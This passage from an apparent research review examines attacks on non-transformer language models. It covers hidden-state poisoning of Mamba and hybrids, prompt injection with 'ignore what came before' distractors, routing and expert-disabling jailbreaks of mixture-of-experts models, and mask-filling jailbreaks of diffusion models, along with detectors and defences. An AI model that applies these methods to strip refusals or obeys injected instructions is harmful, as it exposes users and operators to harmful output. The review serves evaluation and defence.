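| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | 0.033 | 0.053 | 0.004 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | Hybrid | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano* | Hybrid | 0.892 | 0.926 | 0.683 |

*Tested with a reminder, just before the questions, to remember the target abstract.

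Mamba's score fell by 62% on average, although its accuracy fell only from about 62% to about 55%. The 62% fall comes from one of four versions of the test. In the other three, which added a warning, a reminder or both, the score fell by about 40%.

The drop is probably still real. Mamba answered 61.5% of 960 questions correctly without a trigger, clearly better than guessing, and five of the seven triggers significantly reduced its accuracy, by 5 to 8 percentage points.

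Pythia is a poor control because it started at about 52% accuracy, which left almost no room for a drop. SmolLM3 avoids that problem, since it started with a perfect score that barely changed. But SmolLM3 has had instruction training and is much more capable than Mamba, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no instruction-tuned Mamba of comparable size. At a larger size, Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has had instruction training, could be compared with Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B.

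The benchmark also can't fully separate forgetting from a bias towards one answer. Every abstract has one true and one false statement, so a model that always answered "True" would score 50%, the same as would be expected from a model that had forgotten everything and was guessing. A trigger that only pushed Mamba towards one answer would therefore look like an attack on its memory.

The wording of the triggers suggests that obedience isn't the main explanation. In a wider search, the most damaging trigger imitated a finished answer in which the model reported deleting the earlier text, and it reduced Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points. An almost identical trigger that reported keeping the text still reduced accuracy by 5.4 points. The search tested more than 100 triggers on only 240 questions each, so the 7.5-point drop is probably an overestimate.

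Mamba-2 uses a single decay factor for each group of memory values, so one token can shrink a whole group at once, but an attacker has to affect many groups together. The seven original triggers had mixed effects on Mamba-2. A search guided by another language model then tried 95 triggers, and 37 brought the score to zero. Mamba-2 started at only about 56% accuracy, so this was again a fall of roughly ten points or less.

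### Optimised triggers and a scoring error

Plain-language triggers hardly affected Jamba, but one optimised trigger containing an end-of-text marker reduced its score from nearly perfect to zero. The same trigger lowered Mamba's score to the level of guessing and the transformer Pythia's to zero, but SmolLM3 and two Llama models resisted it. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the trigger probably exploits a broader weakness than the fixed-size memory.

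It may not even have harmed Jamba's answers. The revised paper describes a scoring error that can occur when a program finds the model's answer by skipping as many characters as the prompt contained. If converting the tokens back into text shortens the prompt, the program also skips the start of the answer and marks a correct response as wrong. Le Mercier and colleagues attribute Mamba's zero score with the end-of-text marker alone to this error. The conversion step they describe removes special markers, so the same error could explain some or all of the collapse in Jamba's score.

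The error also seems to have affected their analysis of Mamba's internals. They report a correlation of −0.97 between the size of the activations in a middle block and the benchmark score, over the seven triggers and the case with no trigger. But the trigger that produced the largest activations scores zero only because of the error. With its corrected score, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.1. The middle blocks may still matter, since a trigger optimised to enlarge those activations reduced Mamba's score from 0.275 to 0.117, but this is much weaker evidence than the reported correlation would have provided.

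### Why attention can make up for lost memory

In a hybrid, the attention layers store vectors for earlier tokens separately from the fixed-size memory. The model computes those vectors before it reaches the trigger, so the trigger can't change them. Later tokens can still attend to them, although a damaged memory might affect the queries those tokens use.

Experiments on ordinary retrieval suggest that hybrids depend heavily on their attention layers. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, asked two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6 to find a fact hidden in a long text. With the attention layers switched off, all three failed every time, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question. Keeping about 15% of the attention heads (the units that look up earlier tokens) was enough for near-perfect retrieval. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware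 Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, converted a transformer into a hybrid that kept only 2% of its attention heads and recovered more than 95% of the original model's performance on tasks that rely on retrieval.

These results would explain why Jamba did so well on RoBench-25, but they also make its score harder to interpret. If Jamba answers the questions using attention, it could get them right even after a trigger had emptied its fixed-size memory. A retrieval benchmark is therefore a poor measure of damage to whatever else a hybrid's memory layers do. Michalak and Abreu found that these layers do a good deal. Without any attention, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on a set of basic language tasks, but about 42 points on a harder test of knowledge and reasoning.

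Adding attention only partly makes up for a fixed-size memory. The RecurrentGemma models can attend only to the last 2,048 tokens, so they retain older information only in that memory. In the controlled tests of *Retrievit* (2026), hybrids were better than pure transformers and pure state-space models at finding short sequences of tokens, but transformers did better on a task that required a two-step lookup by position.

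Nemotron-3-Nano has 6 attention layers and 23 Mamba-2 layers, a higher proportion of attention than Jamba's one layer in eight. Its accuracy rose with six of the seven triggers and fell from about 95% to 84% with the seventh. Nobody had searched for triggers aimed specifically at Nemotron, so the result doesn't show how well it would resist an attacker who did. Recent hybrids such as Qwen3.8 27B use other kinds of fixed-size memory, with different update rules, and the experiments on Mamba don't show whether the same triggers would affect them.

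### Forgetting is not a jailbreak

Hidden-state poisoning erases information from a model's memory, but this doesn't necessarily make the model comply with a harmful request. Overwriting the memory doesn't change the weights, which hold the effects of safety training. If the trigger comes after a harmful request, it may also erase the request, so the model can't act on it.

Forgetting could still weaken restrictions that exist only in the prompt. A system prompt may tell a customer-service model not to reveal certain records, or add safety rules to those learned in training. A state-space model that loses this text has to rely on its training alone. That would matter for some models, because the Llama 2 model that Arditi and colleagues edited complied with harmful requests far more often without its default system prompt. Le Mercier and colleagues list forgotten guardrails, access restrictions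 and confidentiality labels among the risks for AI agents, but did not test any of them.

They did test prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document to make the model do a task other than the one the user requested. The next table gives the injected instructions' average success score, from 0 to 1, on three tasks. In the second column of scores, the injected instructions follow text that imitates a finished answer. The third column adds other distracting text, including an order to ignore what came before.

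| Model | Injection alone | With an imitation answer | With all distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba-1.7-Mini | 0.490 | 0.713 | 0.743 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.403 | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.272 | 0.398 | 0.165 |

The full set of distractors helped the attack most on Jamba, where it raised the score by 0.253. It raised the score by 0.107 on the smaller Llama model and lowered it by 0.107 on the larger one. Le Mercier and colleagues see this as evidence that poisoning makes hybrids more vulnerable to injection.

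The middle column makes that conclusion less certain. An imitation answer alone multiplied the score by about 1.46 on both Jamba and Llama 3.3 70B, which has no fixed-size memory to poison. The larger Llama model resisted the full set only because the instruction to ignore earlier text made the attack less effective. Jamba may be more vulnerable because of its memory, but its training also differs from that of the Llama models, and the experiment did not measure whether its memory had lost any information.

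No one has tested whether poisoning lowers refusal. The closest evidence comes from Bosco and Srinivasan, who held Falcon-Mamba's step size constant and found that it still refused. This does not rule out an effect, because poisoning exploits individual tokens' control over how fast the memory decays, and a constant step size removes that control. Measuring how much of the memory survives the optimised suffix that jailbroke Falcon-Mamba in their tests would help show whether the suffix works by overwriting earlier text.

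A direct test would compare how often a model refuses after a trigger and after harmless text of the same length, with and without safety instructions in the system prompt. If the trigger reduced refusals only when the instructions were present, the attack would be erasing them from the model's memory. If it reduced refusals in both cases, poisoning could be a jailbreak that doesn't depend on erasing those instructions.

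### Detecting poisoned text

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) proposes screening documents before a model reads them. CLASP runs the text through Mamba and summarises the output of 26 of Mamba's blocks at each token. A separate classifier uses these summaries to label each token as malicious or harmless. Because CLASP doesn't need access to the model it protects, it can screen input for any model. It processes about 1,000 tokens a second and needs less than 4 GB of graphics memory.

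The researchers tested the detector on 2,483 CVs, which people might tamper with to manipulate an automated hiring system. They made three versions of each CV: the original, one with triggers, and one with harmless phrases in the same places. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of malicious items the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Test | F1 for whole documents |
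|---|---|
| Triggers seen in training, new CVs | 99.3% |
| One trigger left out of training at a time | 96.9% |
| Groups of structurally different triggers left out, average | 91.6% |
| Groups of structurally different triggers left out, worst case | 82.2% |

For individual tokens, the F1 score on familiar triggers was 95.9%.

CLASP's results would be less impressive on real document collections, because triggers would be rarer than in the test set, where a third of the documents contained them. If only 100 of 10,000 CVs contained triggers, CLASP would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 40 harmless CVs at the error rates in the first row. At the worst-case rates, it would catch about 83 and wrongly flag more than 900. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review whatever it flags, partly because common features of CVs, such as semicolons and the word "I", can cause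 false alarms.

CLASP may also be detecting suspicious text rather than damage to memory. For at least two of its 15 triggers, Mamba's zero scores on RoBench-25 came from the scoring error. With one of them, Mamba's corrected accuracy was 59.7%, almost the same as without a trigger. A filter that catches such text can still be useful against prompt injection, but its accuracy isn't evidence that the text erased anything. The evaluation also covered only CVs and didn't include attackers who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

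A monitor could instead measure how fast the memory decays. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) reports an F1 score of 96.1% for this approach, falling to 84.2% against an attacker who adapts to it. Most of the tests used a Mamba model with only 130 million parameters, and some of the reported reasoning scores are implausibly high for a model that small, so the results need replication on larger models.

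## Mixture-of-experts models: attacks on routing

Mixture-of-experts models have a router, which dense transformers lack. An attacker who can influence the router may be able to keep a harmful request away from the experts that would help refuse it. Several teams report high success rates for attacks based on this idea, but it is harder to show that they succeed because of the router.

### How a router chooses experts

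At each expert layer, the router gives every expert a score for the current token. If zᵢ is the score of expert i, the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities. If x is the token's vector and fᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is a weighted sum over those k experts:

output = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(x).

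In some models, the weight wᵢ is pᵢ. Others rescale the weights of the chosen experts to add up to 1. Many recent models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the scores.

For example, suppose that a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 2.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 0, and that it runs the two with the highest scores. These are A and B, with rescaled weights of 0.71 and 0.29. Suppose also that each expert's output is a single number measuring how strongly it pushes the model towards refusing: 1 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. The total push is 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 5, or about 2.2. If different wording lowers B's score from 1.1 to 0.9, C takes B's place and the push falls by two-thirds, to about 0.7.

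An attacker who controls the running model can exclude B directly, but one who can only send text has to find wording that changes the scores. In a real model, both also have to deal with dozens of layers, any of which may contribute to refusal.

### Is refusal concentrated in a few experts?

Routing attacks would be most effective if a few experts produced most refusals. Safety training could cause this, because each training example directly updates only the experts that process its tokens, so if harmful requests mostly go to certain experts, those experts will learn the most about refusing. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also gives some reason to focus on experts, which replace a model's feed-forward networks. In two pairs of models, moving weights from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training transferred refusal mainly through the feed-forward networks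 rather than through attention.

The best evidence that safety behavior is concentrated in a few experts comes from *RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which retrained five to eight experts in each of five open models. With the chosen experts retrained, DeepSeek-V2-Lite gave useful answers to 61.5% of harmful requests, compared with 8.2% when the same number of random experts were retrained and 68.5% when all experts were.

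This shows that changing a few experts is enough to undo refusal, but not that those experts had been responsible for it. Zhang and colleagues chose experts that the model uses more for harmful requests than for ordinary ones. Randomly chosen experts may process few of the relevant tokens, so retraining them would have little effect no matter where the model encodes refusal. Choosing experts only by how much the model used them for harmful requests worked almost as well, at 58.5%.

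The same study found that routing depends mostly on topic. Routing changed much less between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request than between requests on different topics. Refusal may therefore happen inside the experts that would handle the topic anyway, since the router doesn't seem to send harmful requests to a separate group of refusal experts.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) subtracted refusal directions from the activations of GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE. Subtracting a direction calculated from a whole layer's output made the models comply with 66% to 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and system prompt. The method was developed for dense transformers, but it still worked on these models despite their complicated routing.

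They then calculated directions from the output of one expert at a time. On average, the direction from the best expert anywhere in the model achieved 78% of the whole-layer method's success rate, while the best from the layer that method had used achieved only 54%. Subtracting the requests that the models answered without any intervention lowers these figures to about 73% and 45%. On Mixtral, the direction from the best expert in that layer had no effect. A single expert can therefore carry a strong refusal signal, but other experts and layers carry it too.

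Experts that the router favoured for harmful prompts were no better than random ones for this purpose, except in GPT-OSS. Even in GPT-OSS, the router spread probability quite evenly across experts. The four chosen experts held about 15% of the total, barely above the 12.5% expected if all 32 were equally likely.

How often an expert runs is also a poor guide to how much it matters. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed seven of the eight active experts from one early or middle layer of OLMoE at a time, and the model's predictions of ordinary text hardly got worse. The predictions were much more sensitive to removals in the last layer.

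### Attacks that need control of the model

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can interfere with its experts directly. In *Large Language Lobotomy*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) switched off experts associated with refusal in eight open models. The average attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 70.4%, usually with fewer than 20% of the experts disabled. The attack disables more experts each time the model refuses, so the 70.4% includes prompts that succeeded on any of several attempts. A fair control would switch off random experts and allow the same number of attempts.

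Interfering with routing can also reduce the quality of the answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how often an attack produced a harmful answer and how often that answer was also coherent, relevant and specific. They compared their attack with SteerMoE and SAFEx, two earlier attacks that change which experts run.

| Attack | Harmful answers | Harmful and useful answers | Loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
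|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining chosen experts (RASET) | 78.6% | 50.5% | 7.5 points |
| Steering the router (SteerMoE) | 47.1% | 12.9% | 10.9 points |
| Switching off experts (SAFEx) | 28.9% | 6.6% | 24.5 points |

The judge rated 3.1% of answers as harmful when no attack was used. If it had ignored the quality of the answers, the two routing attacks would have looked several times as effective as they were.

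An attacker with the weights doesn't need to target experts. Subtracting a whole-layer refusal direction worked at least as well as most of the expert-level methods that Marbut and colleagues tried. Ordinary fine-tuning also works. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) found that training on 300 harmful examples raised attack success to between 53% and 94% on four mixture-of-experts models. Routing attacks would add more to the overall risk if they worked through text prompts against services whose weights the attacker can't access.

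### Attacks that run as text

*RouteHijack* (Xu and Belguith, 2026) presents adversarial suffixes designed to change which experts a model uses. As with GCG, an attacker needs white-box access to build a suffix but not to use it. The suffixes raised average attack success across seven mixture-of-experts models from 7.1% to 69.3%, compared with 21.9% for GCG. They reduced average performance on five ordinary language benchmarks by only 1.3 points.

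Just before the answer began, the suffixes lowered the routing probability assigned to experts associated with refusal by an average of 29%. But across the seven models, the size of this fall correlates only weakly with the attack's success rate (about 0.25). On Hunyuan-A13B, the probability rose by about 5%, yet the attack succeeded on 72.2% of requests.

The suffix search also aimed to make the model less likely to start its answer with a refusal, an objective unrelated to experts. When Xu and Belguith removed this objective and targeted only routing, average success fell to 29.1%. Targeting routing therefore seems to contribute to the attack, but most of the attack's success depends on combining it with a more general way of suppressing refusal.

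In another test, the researchers presented the harmful request and suffix as an image to three mixture-of-experts vision-language models. Average success rose from 2.47% to 38.7%. The attack can therefore work through images, but this is weak evidence of transfer between models, because they appear to have built the suffixes on the target models themselves.

### What transfer between siblings shows

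Xu and Belguith also tried suffixes on sibling models, without adapting them to the new target.

| Source | Target | No attack | With the suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.4% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | 0.6% | 27.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Notux 8x7B | 23.9% | 41.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE Chat | Version fine-tuned for code | 88.9% | 95.9% |
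| Qwen1.5-MoE Chat | Version fine-tuned on how-to articles | 18.5% | 83.3% |
| Average | | 27.7% | 61.2% |

The code model had almost no safety training left to overcome. Without that model, the average rises from 12.4% to 52.6%, so the suffixes transfer between related models.

This doesn't show that they transfer because of a common architecture. Sibling models also have the same tokenizer, much of the same training and similar or identical starting weights. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, soft prompts transferred well between fine-tuned versions of a single dense model, although they rarely work on independently trained models. A suffix unrelated to routing could therefore transfer between these siblings too.

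*MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a different text attack on routing, using fine-tuned versions of six open mixture-of-experts models. The average success rate was 8% with no attack, 29% with ordinary GCG and 38% with the routing attack. GCG, which doesn't target the router, therefore achieved about 70% of the routing attack's improvement over no attack, and targeting the router added the other nine percentage points.

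*RouteHijack* does not test transfer to dense models or to mixture-of-experts models from unrelated families. Researchers would need to try the same suffix on a dense model to find out whether the attack exploits the router. The Qwen3 series would suit this test because it includes both dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same tokenizer. If a suffix built on Qwen3-30B-A3B worked as well on the dense Qwen3-14B as on the other mixture-of-experts models in the series, it would be exploiting something other than the router.

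Fei and colleagues came close to running this test. They tried their attack on six commercial services, using text built on open models from the same developer or family where possible. They list one target, Phi-4, as a mixture-of-experts model, but Microsoft describes it as dense. Adding the routing attack to an existing jailbreak prompt raised the number of successes on Phi-4 from zero to seven out of about 110 requests. Text designed to steer a router may therefore have had a small effect on a model without one, but seven successes on one model are too few to confirm this.

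The attack was generally weak against commercial services. Alone, it succeeded on 0% to 10% of requests, averaging about 4%, compared with 1.5% for plain requests. Adding it to an existing jailbreak called FFA raised the average success rate by only about five points, from about 35% to 39.7%. Fei and colleagues emphasise an increase from 20.8% to 39.7%, but 20.8% is the average for several different jailbreaks. Their tables don't include FFA combined with an ordinary GCG string, a comparison that would show whether the five-point gain depends on routing.

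Xu and Belguith call their method "architecture-agnostic" because it works on three types of mixture-of-experts model: those with ordinary routing, those with shared experts and those that divide experts into groups. Te Lintelo and colleagues use the same label for their attack, which switches off experts. The label depends on which designs researchers compare, and both attacks are architecture-specific in the sense used here because they are designed for models with a router.

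### Training safety across routes

SafeMoE defends a mixture-of-experts model by penalising changes in its routing during fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues tested it against their attack on three models, the rate of useful harmful answers fell only from 61.2% to 46.2%. The attack leaves most of the routing alone and changes what the experts do, so protecting only the routing can't stop it.

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all of OLMoE for safety, after which it responded safely to at least 99% of prompts from each of three kinds of jailbreak. When they forced the fine-tuned model to process the same prompts with its original routing, the rate fell to between 54% and 61%. Much of the training had apparently taught the router to avoid vulnerable experts, leaving those experts only partly fixed.

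Their alternative, RASA, alternates between two steps. It first trains the experts that successful jailbreaks use unusually often, with the routing held fixed. It then trains the router to route a jailbreak prompt more like the plain version of the same request, which the model already refuses. With RASA, restoring the original routing reduced the safe-response rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours RASA, because it had changed the routing much less, so restoring it was a smaller disruption.

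The next table shows results after training on all three kinds of jailbreak together. The last column is the share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model refused.

| Model | Safe responses to reordered text | To nested stories | To persuasion | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| OLMoE with RASA | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
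| Qwen3-30B-A3B with RASA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

Qwen3 became almost five times as likely to refuse harmless requests, though fine-tuning the whole model led to much higher refusal rates of 50% to 97%. General ability didn't fall noticeably. Protection depended on the attacks used in training. A version of Qwen3 trained only on persuasion attacks gave no safe responses to attacks that reordered text.

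Liang and colleagues then attacked OLMoE with text designed to avoid the repaired experts. The attack succeeded on 85% of requests with the original model, 60% after ordinary fine-tuning and 12% after RASA. This result is encouraging but covers only one attack on one small model. Against attackers who adapted over several turns, even a model treated with an extended version of RASA responded safely only about half the time.

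SEAL, a method from Meng and colleagues, trains only the shared experts, which process every token, so an attacker can't route around them. It changes at most 0.25% of a model's parameters and reduced average scores on five capability benchmarks by less than one point.

| Model | Plain harmful requests, before → after | Jailbreaks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% |
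| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% |

SEAL worked much better on plain harmful requests than on jailbreaks. On Qwen1.5-MoE, training a similar number of parameters in other experts was less effective, so it matters that the shared experts always run. A variant of SEAL reduced the success rate of plain requests to 13.1%, and also training three of the other experts in each layer reduced it to 8.2%. But with this extra training, 61.8% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 56.5% for the variant alone.

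The defence can also make attacks more successful. When attackers disabled safety-related neurons in the other experts of Qwen3.5, plain harmful requests succeeded 13.2% of the time with SEAL and 5.9% without it. Meng and colleagues think Qwen3.5's shared expert is too small to compensate for the damage. SEAL can't protect models without shared experts, such as Mixtral, but many recent models have them, including Kimi K2, Gemma 4 26B-A4B and the DeepSeek V4 family.

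*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes removing hazardous knowledge rather than strengthening refusal. Its method moves the knowledge into particular experts, which developers can then remove. On Qwen3.5, this reduced the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, where guessing would score 25%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. If the hazardous knowledge is really gone, no jailbreak can recover it, including one that targets routing. But removable experts aren't clearly the best way to remove knowledge. RMU, an existing method, left the hazardous-biology score higher on Qwen3.5, at 44.1%, but didn't reduce the MMLU score. On Gemma 4, RMU removed more hazardous knowledge than the new method and preserved more general knowledge.

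## Diffusion models: the same content in a different format

Routers and fixed-size memories change how a model computes the next word, but models with them usually still write from left to right, whereas diffusion language models do not. LLaDA, an open eight-billion-parameter model that appears in most research on the subject, is a transformer, but its attention runs in both directions and it can fill in the words of an answer in any order.

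### Masked generation, step by step

Suppose someone asks where the cat slept, and the model has six positions for its answer, all masked at first. At each step, the model predicts a word for every masked position, using the question and any words already filled in on either side. It then keeps the predictions it is most confident about and leaves the other positions masked.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
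|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | – | cat | – | on | – | – |
| 2 | The | cat | slept | on | – | – |
| 3 | The | cat | slept | on | the | sofa |

The model chose "slept" knowing that "on" would follow it, which a left-to-right model can't do. In the basic version of the method, the model never changes a word once it has committed to it. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a word's position in the text therefore doesn't determine when a diffusion model writes it.

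The same process can complete a partly written text, in which a user has set some words and masked the rest. Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Devil Behind the Mask* that this is useful for editing a sentence or filling in a form.

### Why a learned refusal may not fit

In a left-to-right model, refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. Once the model has written an apology, the rest of the refusal tends to follow. Safety training may change little beyond that opening, which researchers call shallow alignment. When a diffusion model completes a partly written text, the opening may already be fixed, and an apology in the middle wouldn't match the fixed words around it. Wen and colleagues argue that the model's tendency to keep the text coherent can then outweigh its tendency to refuse.

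In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) measured how far into an answer safety training reaches. They filled in harmful answers to 150 requests one position at a time. At each step, they compared a safety-trained LLaDA model's predictions, P, with those of the base model, Q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)),

where the sum runs over all possible words w. If the safety-trained model gives a refusal word a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 10%, with everything else counted as one alternative, the divergence is about 1.76. If the probabilities are 12% and 10%, it is about 0.002. In the experiment, the divergence was high for the first few steps and then fell quickly, whether the researchers filled the positions from left to right, at random or in order of the model's confidence. Someone who supplies a half-finished answer therefore starts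 the model at a point where its safety training has little effect.

Wang and colleagues tested this by fixing a short phrase somewhere in the answer before generation began. They gave safety-trained models a phrase of agreement and base models a refusal. The table shows the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers.

| Model | Fixed phrase | None | At the start | Three-quarters of the way through |
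|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained | Agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 29.7% |
| Dream, safety-trained | Agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, base | Refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 41.9% |
| Dream, base | Refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 60.4% |

They conclude that early commitments affect safety wherever they appear in the answer. That is a fair reading for LLaDA, but position matters much more for Dream, where a phrase late in the answer had little effect in either direction.

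### An attack that needs gaps

Wen and colleagues' attack, DIJA, exploits gap-filling directly. The attacker has to control which positions are masked but doesn't need the model's weights. DIJA succeeded on 81% to 88% of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench when tested on four open diffusion models. Without the attack, the same models complied with 0%, 0%, 1% and 33% of the requests.

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of access is white-box or black-box. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen et al., 2026) calls it white-box because it assumes so much control over generation. *MaskForge* (Ma, Zhao et al., 2026) calls it black-box because the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. Anyone running an open model has this control, but customers of a commercial service have it only if the vendor lets them fix parts of the answer. *MaskForge* notes that Inception already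 offers structured output, in which its model fills in the fields of a form, but the paper's experiments cover only open models.

DIJA is architecture-specific because ordinary left-to-right models have no masked positions to fill. This does not show whether attacks developed for left-to-right models also work on diffusion models.

### Direct prompts and recast material

The cleanest test of transfer between the two ways of generating text comes from Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*. They took AutoDAN, an automated search for natural-sounding jailbreak prompts, and applied it directly to four diffusion models. They also ran it on an autoregressive model, Mistral 7B, and recast material obtained from that model for the diffusion format. These are the success rates on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests:

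| Target | No attack | AutoDAN, applied directly | Recast material |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 17.7% | 11.5% | 76.0% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 76.5% |
| Dream | 0.0% | 6.5% | 76.5% |
| MMaDA | 29.0% | 0.8% | 61.3% |

AutoDAN did worse than no attack on three of the four models when applied directly. Recast material worked on all four, and it still succeeded on 56.5% to 73.0% of requests when it came from Vicuna 7B instead of Mistral. A second attack showed the same pattern at lower rates. Its direct prompts succeeded on 6.8% to 9.8% of requests, and material recast from Mistral succeeded on 32.0% to 42.0%.

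The recast input contains material that the direct prompt lacks, so the increase can't be attributed to format alone. This also isn't transfer in the strict sense, because the diffusion model doesn't receive the prompt that worked on Mistral. Still, the result shows that a prompt's failure on a diffusion model is poor evidence that the model is safe from the underlying attack.

### How benchmark, baseline and judge change the verdict

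Not every attack designed for autoregressive models failed when applied directly to diffusion models. ReNeLLM places a harmful request inside a harmless-looking task. In Gan and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 49% to 78% of requests in JailbreakBench but 2.5% to 38% in HarmBench. Each entry in the next table gives the success rate without the attack, then with it. The table also includes Wen and colleagues' JailbreakBench results for the same attack and models.

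| Target | HarmBench, Gan | JailbreakBench, Gan | JailbreakBench, Wen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 17.7% → 34.2% | 11% → 78% | 0% → 80% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 16.7% → 38.0% | 5% → 76% | 1% → 76% |
| Dream | 0.0% → 6.5% | 0% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% |
| MMaDA | 29.0% → 2.5% | 57% → 49% | 33% → 4% |

MMaDA complied with 57% of the requests without any attack and with 49% of the same requests under attack. The attack slightly reduced compliance, but without that 57% baseline, its 49% success rate would look like strong transfer.

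Whether ReNeLLM appears to transfer to Dream depends on which model judges the answers. Gan and colleagues found a success rate of 11.5% using Llama Guard 4 on JailbreakBench, while Wen and colleagues found 74% using Llama 3 70B. Both papers give the answers the same average harmfulness score, 2.5 out of 5, so the higher rate probably reflects a more lenient judge rather than more harmful answers. He and colleagues also found a low rate for Dream, 11%. All three teams found that ReNeLLM transferred well to the two LLaDA models, with success rates of 63% to 80%.

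AutoDAN's failure is less certain than Gan and colleagues' table suggests. Ma and colleagues ran AutoDAN on HarmBench requests and found success rates of 71.5% on LLaDA, 68.0% on LLaDA 1.5, 53.0% on Dream and 72.5% on a version of MMaDA. These rates were 42 to 44 percentage points higher than those for plain requests on the first three models, and 10 points higher on MMaDA.

The two teams used different judges, but on plain requests to LLaDA and Dream their results were only about nine points apart. Judges may disagree more about attacked prompts, and the teams may have run AutoDAN's search differently. Some of the answers counted as successes were probably not very harmful. Ma and colleagues scored AutoDAN's answers at 3.2 to 3.7 out of 5 for harmfulness on these four models, compared with 4.5 to 4.7 for their own attack. PAIR, which uses another language model to reword requests, was a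 more extreme case. It succeeded on 67% of JailbreakBench requests to LLaDA, but with an average harmfulness score of only 1.31, where 1 is the lowest possible.

In these results, how well autoregressive jailbreaks transfer to diffusion models varies with the attack, the target and the judge. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, repeats an earlier finding that they transfer poorly, but the results don't support a general claim that they fail.

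### Does gradual generation make a model safer?

He and colleagues argue that diffusion models have some built-in resistance because later steps can correct an unsafe start. Let D be the probability that the text at a given step is unsafe. If each step leaves at most a share α of that probability, then a starting value of δ shrinks after T steps to at most

δ × αᵀ.

With δ = 0.8, α = 0.9 and 32 steps, the bound is about 2.7%.

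The formula follows easily from the assumption that every step reduces the risk, but that assumption is in dispute. To test it, the researchers attacked LLaDA 1.5 with GCG suffixes and sampled answers at each step, counting an answer as safe if it contained certain stock phrases. The estimated risk fell as generation went on. GCG succeeded on 16% of requests, compared with about 50% in another team's study of Llama 3 8B. But the two models had different safety training, and the researchers made LLaDA 1.5 write from left to right, so the test provides little evidence about writing in any order.

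They also found that three black-box attacks succeeded less often on diffusion models than on GPT-4o, but these models, too, differ in developer and training as well as architecture. Wen and colleagues found that diffusion models and several autoregressive models had broadly similar resistance to existing attacks.

The supposed protection also fails against attacks that hide a request inside a larger task. With ReNeLLM, which also rewords the request, the estimated risk stayed high throughout generation. The attack's success depended mostly on the larger task, since its success rate on LLaDA fell from 63% to 9% when the researchers kept only the rewording. A simpler attack of the same kind succeeded on 86% of JailbreakBench requests with LLaDA and 33% with Dream. It needs only black-box access, and it worked on five of ten requests to Google's Gemini Diffusion. With so few requests, the true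 rate could be between about 19% and 81%.

This weakness is not specific to diffusion, since ReNeLLM's developers designed it for autoregressive models.

### From a diffusion model to autoregressive ones

*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in the opposite direction, using prompts built on LLaDA, which was trained as a diffusion model from the start. Building the prompts required white-box access to LLaDA, but the researchers then sent them to other models as ordinary text. The table shows results for eight of the 12 targets on two sets of requests.

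| Target | Type | JailBreakV-28K | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Autoregressive | 86.9% | 93% |
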